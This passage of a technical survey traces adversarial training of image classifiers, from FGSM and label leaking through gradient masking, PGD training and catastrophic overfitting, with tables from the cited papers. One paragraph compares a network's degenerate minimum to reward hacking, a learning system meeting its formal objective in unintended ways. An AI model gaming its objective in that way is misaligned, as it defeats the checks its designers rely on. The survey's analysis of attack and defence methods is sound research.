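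They called this effect label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal that label to the network. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows how. If zⱼ is the score for label j and pⱼ its probability, then

∂L/∂x = Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x − ∂z_y/∂x

Only the last term depends on the correct label y, so for a given image and network, each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels can produce a different pattern of plus and minus ε. A network that learns to recognize these patterns can infer the label from the perturbation, even if it can't identify the object in the photograph. Training can also make the patterns easier to recognize, because it changes the network's gradients.

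He, Li and colleagues tested this directly in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023), using a CIFAR-10 network that had trained on FGSM examples until its accuracy under multi-step attacks collapsed. They gave each image a random label, added the FGSM perturbation computed for that label, and checked whether the network predicted the label. Chance agreement would be 10%, and the perturbation should reduce it, since it is meant to push the network away from the label. The network predicted the random label for up to about 40% of images when ε was 8/255, and for more than 90% when ε was 16/255.

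Much of this ability can be concentrated in a small part of the network. In a network trained with perturbations of size 8/255, removing a single channel from the first layer cut accuracy on FGSM examples from 99.3% to 13.0%, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed. These are extreme cases, since the networks had already collapsed, but they show that a single-step perturbation can carry label information and that a network can learn to use it. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* reports that, after such a collapse, the label information from some images also works when added to other images.

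Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. The count shows how many correct answers depend on the choice of attack. It doesn't prove that the network derived the label from the perturbation, because the attack without the label may have been more effective on those images.

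The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used attacks that don't need the true label, such as one that targets the network's least likely label. That label depends only on the image and the network, so the perturbation can't contain anything about the correct label that isn't already in the image. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict. For testing, they recommended replacing the true label in FGSM with the network's most likely label, or using an attack that moves the whole set of predicted probabilities away from its values on the clean image.

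For training, they recommended a step towards the least likely label or a random one, because FGSM with the predicted label worked badly. After 90,000 training steps, they tested several networks with ordinary FGSM at ε = 16:

| Training attack | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|
| None | 36.7% |
| Random signs | 32.7% |
| FGSM with the predicted label | 40.0% |
| Step towards the least likely label | 72.2% |
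| Step towards a random label | 72.5% |
| FGSM with the true label | 83.2% |

When the network classifies an image correctly, the predicted and true labels are the same, so both give the same FGSM perturbation. The gap between 40.0% and 83.2% must therefore come from the training images that the network misclassified, where only one of the two perturbations was built from the correct label. But the networks trained on steps towards the least likely label or a random label resisted FGSM without training on perturbations built from the true label.

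Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found that a network can still be more accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones when the attack used in training avoids the true label. They trained a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network with the least-likely-label attack and tested it with ordinary FGSM at ε = 16. Its accuracy was 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% on FGSM images.

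They explained this by the shape of the loss. In a similar but shallower network, the gradient at an FGSM image pointed slightly against the gradient at the clean image when ε was between about 1 and 3. A longer step in the original direction then lowers the loss again, and if the loss falls below its starting value, the attack has helped the network. This explanation is compatible with the first, because a network that recognizes the perturbation for label y must also have a low loss for y at the end of the step. But higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones doesn't, on its own, prove that the network learned a code for the labels during training.

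### The 2014 network re-examined

Label leaking could also have affected the 2014 result, since Goodfellow and colleagues had used FGSM with the true label throughout. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network and found label leaking there too. The effect was greatest at ε = 0.3, where 79 of the 10,000 test images had leaked labels.

At ε = 0.25, the adversarially trained network's FGSM error of 17.9% means about 1,790 misclassified images, and at most 79 labels leaked. Counting all 79 as errors would raise the error rate only to about 18.7%, far below the 89.4% of the network without adversarial training, so leaking explains little of the 2014 improvement. The adversarially trained network made more errors on adversarial images than on clean ones at all seven values of ε that Kurakin and colleagues list, from 0.05 to 0.5, which is why nobody had noticed the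 leaking earlier.

The count doesn't address the objection Bastani and colleagues raised. A network can resist single-step attacks without using the label and still fail against an iterative attack, as the ImageNet network did.

### Did poor transfer make up for the weakness?

Kurakin and colleagues thought the failure against iterative attacks might matter less in practice, because an attacker without access to the network would have to rely on transfer.

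To measure how often adversarial examples transfer between networks, Kurakin and colleagues took four networks with ordinary training: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting points, a third version with different units, and the newer Inception v4. They attacked 1,000 images on one network, kept the adversarial examples that fooled it, and counted how many also fooled another. Between the two copies of Inception v3 at ε = 16, the transfer rate was 56% to 58% for FGSM, 41% to 46% for the basic iterative attack, and 13% to 15% for the iterative least-likely-label attack, even though this last attack fooled the network it was computed on more than 99% of the time. They suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of one particular network.

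Neither single-step nor iterative examples would then work well for an attacker without access to the adversarially trained network. Single-step examples transfer well, but the network resists them, while iterative examples would defeat the network but seldom transfer. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that this gave the network "indirect robustness" against such attackers.

The experiment didn't test that conclusion, because none of the four networks had been adversarially trained. The next year, Na and colleagues found that iterative examples transfer better between two networks trained in the same way.

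## 2017: why single-step training looked robust and was not

Kurakin and colleagues had expected poor transfer of adversarial examples between networks to protect their ImageNet network from attackers who couldn't see inside it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017) tested the same network and found that single-step examples from other networks fooled it more often than those computed on the network itself.

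A white-box attacker can also run any transfer attack, so if a white-box attack causes fewer errors than a transferred one, it has failed to find some perturbations that fool the model.

### A second way to minimize the training loss

Single-step training lowers the loss only at the point FGSM produces, and the loss there may be far below the highest loss within the allowed perturbations. A flexible enough network can bring the FGSM loss close to zero either by becoming robust, so that the highest loss is also close to zero, or by changing its gradient at the image so that FGSM produces a harmless point while the highest loss stays large. Tramèr and colleagues called the second outcome a degenerate global minimum. The training objective does not favour robustness over this outcome, because the training loss is equally low in both cases.

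An image with a single pixel is enough to show how this works. Let ε be 0.3, and suppose the loss depends on the change to the pixel as follows:

| Change to the pixel | −0.3 | −0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | +0.15 | +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.49 | 2.99 |

The loss is flat to the left of −0.01 and climbs with a slope of 10 to the right of +0.01. Between those points it falls gently, with a gradient of −1 at the original image.

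FGSM therefore moves the pixel to −0.3, where the loss is 0.11 and the network still gives the correct label a probability of about 90%. At +0.3 the loss is 2.99 and the probability is 5%. If there are ten labels, some other label must be more probable, so the network misclassifies the image.

The mixed objective of 2014, with α = 0.5, comes to (0.10 + 0.11)/2 = 0.105 here. A robust network with a loss of about 0.10 over the whole range would score almost the same. Including the clean image doesn't help, because the loss is low there too. No training step evaluates the loss at +0.3, so none is aimed at lowering it.

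The example also shows where the gradient-penalty account of the mixed objective fails. For small ε, the objective is roughly the clean loss plus (1 − α)ε‖g‖₁, which would be 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.25. The actual value is 0.105, because training has curved the loss close to the image without reducing its slope at the image itself.

This is a case of gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations still exist but the model's gradients don't lead attacks to them. The term comes from earlier work by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues also compared the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which a learning system does well on its formal objective in a way its designers didn't intend.

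### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading slope covers only a small area around the image, an attack can avoid it by computing the gradient somewhere else. Tramèr and colleagues first move every pixel up or down at random by α, which here stands for a distance and not for the weight in the mixed objective. They then use the rest of the allowance for an ordinary gradient step:

x′ = x + α·(random signs)

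x_adv = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∂L/∂x, computed at x′)

R+FGSM keeps the perturbed image within ε of the original image and still needs only one gradient. The ImageNet experiments used α = ε/2.

In the one-pixel example, a random step of +0.15 reaches a point where the loss is 1.49 and the slope is 10. The gradient step then adds another 0.15, which raises the loss to 2.99. A random step of −0.15 lands on the flat part, where the gradient is zero and the attack gets no further. The attack succeeds half the time, so a few repetitions make success very likely.

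An attack with two gradient steps of 0.15 and no random step does worse. Its first step goes to −0.15, where the slope is zero, so the second gradient doesn't help.

### The evidence on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues studied the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 2016 and applied the same training to a second large network, Inception ResNet v2. Both networks were trained on adversarial examples made with a single step towards the least likely label. The table gives top-1 error rates, with ε = 16/256 for every attack. For the transfer attack, it shows the result for the source network whose examples caused the highest error.

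| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, adversarial | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| Single step, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| Single step, transferred | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then single step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

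Under the white-box single-step attack, adversarial training appeared to cut Inception v3's error by 43 percentage points. When the attack took a random step first, the reduction fell to about 15 points. The 2016 results had already shown that little protection remained under 20 gradient steps, but the randomized attack needs only one gradient, so extra computation can't explain its success.

The transferred examples came from Inception v4, a network with ordinary training. They raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 36.3%, even though the attack did not use its parameters. The ordinary Inception v3's error was 43.8% on examples from the same source, so adversarial training still reduced the error, but by about 7.5 points instead of 43.

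For the adversarially trained Inception v3, the randomized attack was also stronger than the attack with two gradient steps, as in the one-pixel example. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. Against the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, however, two gradient steps did slightly more damage than the randomized attack. Masking therefore occurred in both networks but seems to have been more severe in Inception v3.

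### Checking that the gradient misleads

To measure masking more directly, Tramèr and colleagues compared the losses reached by the single-step attack and an iterative attack on 1,000 test images. On average, the single-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on the ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained version. The corresponding figures for Inception ResNet v2 were 17% and 8%.

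The 19% and 7% figures make sense only as shares of the maximum loss, although their paper describes the attack as getting "within" 19% of the optimum. If they were distances from the maximum, adversarial training would have improved the attack, since 7% is closer than 19%. The true shares may be lower still, because the iterative attack gives only a lower bound on the highest loss.

Although 19% is a small share, the single step caused an error rate of 69.6% on the ordinary network. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an iterative attack can keep raising the loss long after the predicted label has changed. The drop from 19% to 7% is therefore better evidence of masking than either figure alone.

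They also compared the directions of the single-step and multi-step perturbations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.13 for the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. So after adversarial training, the single gradient gave almost no information about where a multi-step search would end up.

The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so training had not simply flattened the loss around the images and left the attack no usable slope. The rise is also evidence against treating single-step training as a gradient penalty at this perturbation size, since a penalty on steepness should have made the gradient shorter. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had confirmed the gradient-penalty account only for much smaller perturbations.

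Plots of the loss around individual images showed the same thing. One axis followed the signs of the network's own gradient, and the other followed a perpendicular perturbation taken from another Inception network. The loss curved sharply very close to the image, and its slope there poorly predicted its shape further out.

Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also less harmful to other networks. Those computed on the ordinary Inception v3 raised the error rate of the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 from 19.6% on clean images to 38.0%, while those computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 raised it to 30.8%. If the trained network had only learned to recognize one kind of perturbation, that perturbation should have stayed as harmful as before to a network that had never trained on it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the training had made the attack itself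 weaker.

Some evidence suggests that this reading is too simple. Perturbations from the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 gave the adversarially trained Inception v3 an error rate of 35.9%, about the same as perturbations from ordinary networks did, and were weak only against ordinary networks. Part of the loss of strength may therefore occur because examples transfer less well between networks trained in different ways.

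Tramèr and colleagues also counted the directions in which each network was vulnerable. For 500 correctly classified images, they searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that fooled the network, each partly aligned with the gradient. On the ordinary Inception v3, they found more than 50 for 30% of the images. On the adversarially trained one, with ε of at least 10 on the 255-step scale, they found none for about 80% of the images but 90 or more for most of the rest. Because the search relied on the gradient, finding none could mean that the network was robust or that its gradient was masked. The images with 90 or more show that where the gradient was informative, the network was often vulnerable in nearly every direction they tried.

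### The same experiments on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the main tests on MNIST with ε = 0.3. Networks A, B and C were convolutional, and D had four fully connected layers of 300 units. B used input dropout, which sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero at each training step. B* was B without input dropout. The table shows the share of an iterative attack's loss that FGSM reached before and after adversarial training, followed by the error rates of the adversarially trained networks.

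| Network | Share before | Share after | FGSM, white-box | Random step, then FGSM | FGSM, strongest transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 0% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B | 25% | 8% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B* | 23% | 1% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C | 25% | 0% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| D | 49% | 16% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

In every network except B, the random step and the transfer attack both caused more errors than white-box FGSM. For B*, the random step raised the error rate almost tenfold. Training had therefore produced gradient masking on small networks and simple images as well as on ImageNet.

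D kept the largest share, 16%. Tramèr and colleagues found that this network was very close to linear and thought this made it less prone to the degenerate minimum. The slope of a nearly linear loss can't easily reverse within a short distance of the image.

Model B, which uses input dropout, is the exception. Dropout gives the network a different random selection of pixels each time, so its gradient changes and training covers more varied perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to training with a randomized attack. White-box FGSM caused more errors on B than on B*, but neither the random step nor the transfer attacks caused more than white-box FGSM did. Even so, FGSM reached only 8% of the iterative attack's loss on B, down from 25% before adversarial training, so input dropout limited the masking but did not remove it.

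Input dropout was not a general solution. It slowed training considerably and gave only a marginal benefit when Tramèr and colleagues added it to models A, C and D. They left it out of the ImageNet experiments because earlier work had found that it significantly reduced accuracy on that dataset.

These MNIST networks were trained using their own predicted labels to avoid label leaking. This probably made little difference, because the predicted label was nearly always the true one (clean error was between 0.8% and 2.6%). The ImageNet networks, which were trained on steps towards the least likely label, are better evidence that masking can arise without leaking.

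Tramèr and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training network A on the randomized attack for 100 epochs. The network then classified more than 90% of the randomized single-step examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from 20-step PGD. Randomizing the starting point was not enough to make the network robust, although later work found step sizes for which similar training succeeds.

Tramèr and colleagues had more success with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the adversarial examples from other networks whose parameters stay fixed. The network being trained can't weaken those examples by changing its own gradients. Across 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training, the highest error rate of Inception v3 fell from 40.8% with ordinary adversarial training to about 34%, and that of Inception ResNet v2 fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. The method gave no comparable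 protection against white-box attacks with a random step or several gradient steps. In a 2020 update, they reported that a newer transfer attack had reduced even their most robust ImageNet network to 22% accuracy.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues started from the worst-case objective. Replacing the loss inside the maximization with its linear approximation gives FGSM training, because the approximation is highest at the FGSM point. FGSM training solves the original problem only as far as the approximation holds across the whole box of allowed perturbations, and Tramèr and colleagues had shown that training can make the approximation inaccurate.

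PGD computes a new gradient after every small step, so it doesn't depend on one linear approximation for the whole box. Mądry and colleagues started each attack at a random point in the box, chosen anew each time an image came up in training. They used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, on the 0–255 pixel scale, and 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3 for MNIST.

They compared this with ordinary and FGSM training on CIFAR-10, using a residual network and a version of it with layers ten times as wide. The table gives accuracies, not error rates.

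| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

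The wide network trained with FGSM correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM images, a higher share than of clean images, but none of the PGD images. Both FGSM-trained networks did slightly worse on PGD images than the ordinary networks did.

The networks' training losses are consistent with the degenerate minimum. The average loss on the FGSM examples used in training was 0.0115 for the narrow network and 0.0056 for the wide one, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 99% for the correct label. Both networks had almost completely solved the training problem without becoming robust.

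The randomized single-step attack, R+FGSM, didn't reveal this weakness: the FGSM-trained networks kept accuracies of 90.4% and 95.0% under it. On ImageNet, a random step had been enough to expose the masking, but on CIFAR-10 it took several gradient steps. A network that withstands R+FGSM may therefore still have no robustness.

The PGD-trained networks behaved as expected if their gradients were informative. The random step made FGSM slightly weaker because it used part of the allowed perturbation on directions unrelated to the gradient. PGD with 20 steps did more damage than FGSM, but not vastly more.

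Mądry and colleagues attributed the failure of FGSM training to the network overfitting to a very restricted set of perturbations, and they identified this overfitting with label leaking. They limited the finding to large ε. For small ε, the loss is often linear enough around the image that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack for training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) makes no such exception in its conclusion and describes networks trained with the existing single-step methods as only "(pseudo) robust".

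### Why they dropped the clean images

In 2014, half of the weight in the loss had gone to clean images. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples alone. They don't argue separately against the mixture, but the choice follows from their objective. The unperturbed image is itself one of the allowed points, with δ = 0, so

L(θ, x, y) ≤ max L(θ, x + δ, y)

If training makes the worst-case loss small, the clean loss must be small too. A separate clean term is therefore redundant for minimizing the worst-case loss, and it shifts weight away from that goal.

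Danskin's theorem, a classic result on optimization, gives the other part of the justification. If δ* is the perturbation with the highest loss, and no other perturbation ties with it, then the gradient of the maximum with respect to the parameters is simply

∂L/∂θ, computed at x + δ*

One can therefore find the worst perturbation, treat it as a constant and train on it in the ordinary way. The update ignores the adversary's reaction, which Goodfellow and colleagues had seen as a drawback, but at a true maximum that reaction has no first-order effect. The theorem doesn't guarantee this at an FGSM point that isn't the maximum. In the one-pixel example, lowering the loss at −0.3 may leave the loss of 2.99 at +0.3 unchanged.

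The theorem doesn't strictly apply to PGD training either. It assumes a loss without kinks, but rectified linear units produce them. PGD also finds only approximate local maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different points, often in nearly perpendicular directions, but with very similar losses. This suggested that PGD seldom misses a much higher maximum that another gradient-based attack would find. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might still exist.

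In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", a PGD-trained MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3 under the largest reported attack, which used 100 steps and 20 random restarts. This was a marked change from the 2016 ImageNet experiments, which had found no robustness from multi-step training, though MNIST is a much easier dataset. The method also needed large networks. Very small MNIST networks gave every image the same label when trained with PGD, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

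MNIST may be unusually favourable to this kind of defence. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to black or white therefore removes most perturbations of up to 0.3. With rounded inputs, a convolutional network without adversarial training had an error of at most 11.4% under a white-box iterative attack. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees before the attack, the error of both this network and that of Mądry and colleagues rose to 35%, although it was below 5% on rotated digits without the attack.

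The PGD-trained network had learned something like rounding. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each cut off pixel values below a threshold. In a later version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues suggested that these thresholds mask the gradient when an attack uses an L2 limit. Under that limit, PGD made the network look much more robust than it was, while an attack that uses no gradients found much smaller perturbations that caused errors. So multi-step training had not ruled out gradient masking for perturbations it wasn't designed to resist.

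### What remains of the 2014 gains in robustness

The 2017 experiments show that a network can have low error under white-box FGSM and still have no robustness to a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-trained networks had more than 90% accuracy under FGSM but zero under PGD. On ImageNet, most of the apparent protection disappeared when the attacker added a random step. Low error under a single-step attack is therefore not enough to infer general robustness, and this applies to the 17.9% error that Goodfellow and colleagues measured on their maxout network. The 2017 experiments don't establish how that network would have performed under a stronger attack.

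Some of the resistance to perturbations computed on other networks is real. These perturbations don't depend on the target's gradients, so gradient masking in the target can't weaken them. In the MNIST experiments, adversarial training reduced network A's error on transferred FGSM examples from 41.5–61.5% to 6.5–10.7%, and network D's from 61–74% to around 30%.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training protected a network against some transferred attacks but not others. They computed PGD examples on a wide network with ordinary training. A second ordinary wide network classified none of them correctly, while an FGSM-trained one classified 56.5% correctly. But when the examples came from another FGSM-trained wide network, the defended network got none right. An attacker who knows how the defender trained can therefore train a similar network and compute examples on it that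 defeat the defense.

In the 2014 paper's one result of this kind, examples made on the original maxout network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while the original network's error on its own examples was 89.4%. Some of that difference would probably have appeared without adversarial training, because examples usually fool other networks less often than the one they were made on. Testing the same examples on a second ordinary maxout network would have shown how much. The MNIST results for A and D suggest that adversarial training accounted for a good part of the difference.

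The error of 40.9% in the other direction is harder to interpret. Examples from the adversarially trained network fooled the original network less than half as often as the original's own examples did. Adversarial training may have weakened the attack, as Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their ImageNet networks, or the examples may have transferred imperfectly. Without results for transfer between two ordinary maxout networks, one can't separate these explanations.

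A limited search found no published test of the original 2014 maxout network against a multi-step attack, so how it would fare remains unknown. In the later version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues wrote that the first adversarially trained models were "completely vulnerable" to iterative attacks, but they report experiments only on convolutional and residual networks.

Network D is the closest substitute for the maxout network, since it was also fully connected and used dropout. Adversarial training reduced D's FGSM error from 92.4% to 25.5%, much as it had reduced the maxout network's from 89.4% to 17.9%. After this training, both networks made more errors on transferred examples than on white-box ones, as masking would cause them to do. The maxout network's error was 19.6% on transferred examples and 17.9% on white-box ones, a gap of about three standard errors on 10,000 test images,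 so it is probably not due to chance. If the maxout network behaved like D, a random step alone might have raised its error considerably, as it raised D's to 47.5%.

The 17.9% figure very likely understates the error under the worst allowed perturbations, but no available experiment shows whether the true error is 30% or 100%. The 2014 experiments used ε = 0.25 instead of 0.3, as well as different units and a different stopping rule, so the later results may not apply to them. Any dropout on the input pixels would have brought the maxout network closer to B, where neither the random step nor transfer did more damage than FGSM. MNIST also has a simple robust solution that ImageNet lacks, rounding the pixels, and a network might find part of it even with single-step training.

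## 2018 to 2026: when single-step training does give robustness

After the experiments of 2017, most researchers considered FGSM training ineffective against strong attacks. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter found that it could produce robust networks if the attack started from a random point and took a step of the right size.

### A random start and a tuned step

Their training works as follows:

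1. Draw a random change η for every pixel, anywhere between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at x + η, and move every pixel by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Cut any total change larger than ε back to ε.
4. Train on the resulting image with its original label, leaving out the clean image.

As a formula, the perturbation is

δ = clip(η + α·sign(∂L/∂x, computed at x + η))

where "clip" keeps every entry between −ε and ε.

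Tramèr and colleagues' randomized single-step training used a random step of fixed size and a shorter gradient step, and it had left an MNIST network with only 18.0% accuracy under PGD. Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks with this method and their own, using ten random seeds. The older method averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so its success depended heavily on the seed. The new one averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

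The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
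| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

A shorter run reached 45% in six minutes on one graphics card. The original PGD training of Mądry and colleagues took more than 80 hours on the same hardware, but most of the speedup came from lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needed fewer passes through the data. With the same improvements, PGD training reached 45% in about 17 minutes. On ImageNet, single-step training took 12 hours on four cards and gave 43% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255 and 30% at 4/255.

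Wong and colleagues called their method as effective as PGD training, but their table shows a gap of 4.6 points on CIFAR-10. The claim is better supported on MNIST, where the evidence doesn't depend on any attack. Using the exact verification method of Tjeng and colleagues, they showed that 96.8% of test digits kept their correct label under every perturbation up to 0.1, compared with 96.7% for a PGD-trained network.

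### How the collapse looks during training

Wong and colleagues called the failure behind the two 0.00% rows "catastrophic overfitting." The network is fairly robust for part of its training, then abruptly loses that robustness. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, accuracy under PGD falls to zero on the training images too.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed one FGSM-trained network on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%, so a single gradient step was enough to find nearly the worst perturbation.

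Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a similar network every few dozen batches and found that the drop in robustness took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% over roughly the same period. Pan attributes this rise to the training attack no longer working, so that the network was in effect training on clean data. Images the network had classified by the smallest margins tended to lose robustness first.

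A weak multi-step attack can miss the collapse. When Pan tested the network with three steps of 2/255, its accuracy rose to 86%, but ten-step PGD defeated it.

The simplest remedy is to stop training in time. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy on it fell suddenly. With this check, plain FGSM training kept 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended early.

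### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that a network trained on plain FGSM examples becomes robust only to changes of exactly ε, and that the random start helps because it also produces smaller changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD during training and then setting every pixel's change to ε or −ε, whichever matched its sign. The network was again trained only on corners of the box of allowed perturbations, but its accuracy under PGD attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. The lack of intermediate perturbation sizes therefore can't explain the collapse by itself.

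They proposed that the random start mainly makes the perturbation shorter. Suppose a pixel's gradient is positive. The pixel starts somewhere between −ε and ε, moves up by α, and stops at ε if it would go further. With α = 1.25ε, it reaches the limit 62.5% of the time and otherwise falls short. For an image with d input values, the average L2 length of the perturbation is at most

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

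For α = 1.25ε this comes to 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for plain FGSM. At α = 2ε, the setting that collapsed in the table above, the formula also gives ε√d, because every pixel ends at the limit wherever it started. A shorter perturbation matters because the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance.

If the length of the perturbation is what matters, plain FGSM with a smaller step should do about as well as FGSM with a random start, and it did. With early stopping and a step of 7/255, FGSM without any randomness reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for a full step of 8/255.

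Shortening the step only raises the ε at which training collapses. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, training with a random start had already collapsed at 8/255.

Nor is a short perturbation necessary. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, used stronger noise and removed the clipping. Their method, N-FGSM, trains on

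x + η + α·sign(∂L/∂x, computed at x + η)

with each entry of η drawn between −kε and kε, for some k greater than 1. If α = ε and the noise is roughly independent of the gradient's sign, the squared change per pixel averages ε² + k²ε²/3. For k = 2 the perturbation is about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's, and yet the method collapses less easily than the clipped version.

The two results are compatible if the noise counts as part of the image. The network then trains on noisy copies, and the gradient step away from each copy is not any larger than before. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes almost the same method in these terms, as data augmentation followed by FGSM. Noise alone had given almost no protection in the 2014 controls, but here it helps by keeping the single-step attack effective.

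### Keeping the loss close to linear

FGSM is exact when a network's loss is linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the loss comes to being linear by computing the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. In their CIFAR-10 run, this gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse.

The same thing happened in a network with a single layer of four filters, so depth isn't the cause. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which greatly amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero brought alignment back up from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

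Their repair, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

λ · [1 − cos(∂L/∂x at x, ∂L/∂x at x + η)]

with η drawn uniformly from the box. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, without early stopping.

| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
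| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

Up to ε = 6/255, all the methods did almost equally well. At 16/255, even two-step training was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 14 points across seeds. GradAlign prevented the collapse but remained more than four points behind ten-step training. It also took about three times as long as FGSM training because it differentiates the gradient again.

GradAlign's penalty concerns only the gradient's direction, so a loss can satisfy it by being perfectly linear and still be very steep. Without FGSM examples, GradAlign hardly improved robustness. Adding a penalty on the gradient's length to FGSM training worked at 8/255 (46.69%) but gave an unstable 13.64% at 16/255. Combining linearity with training on the resulting FGSM examples was the most effective of these approaches at the larger ε.

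### Stepping over the harmful perturbation

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) examined how networks classify images along the straight line from an original image to its FGSM version. After a collapse, the network can classify both ends correctly and still misclassify images in an interval between them. The gradient may point in a harmful direction, but the full step goes past that interval. Their method therefore tries several step lengths along the line and trains on the image from the shortest step that fools the network.

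Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found the same pattern in a collapsed network that had trained with ε = 8/255. Its accuracy dropped sharply under FGSM steps of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They blame the fixed size of the perturbation and adjust it during training. If g is the gradient at the start of the step and g′ the gradient at the end, their step size is

min(α_max, α₀ / (1 − r)), with r = sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁

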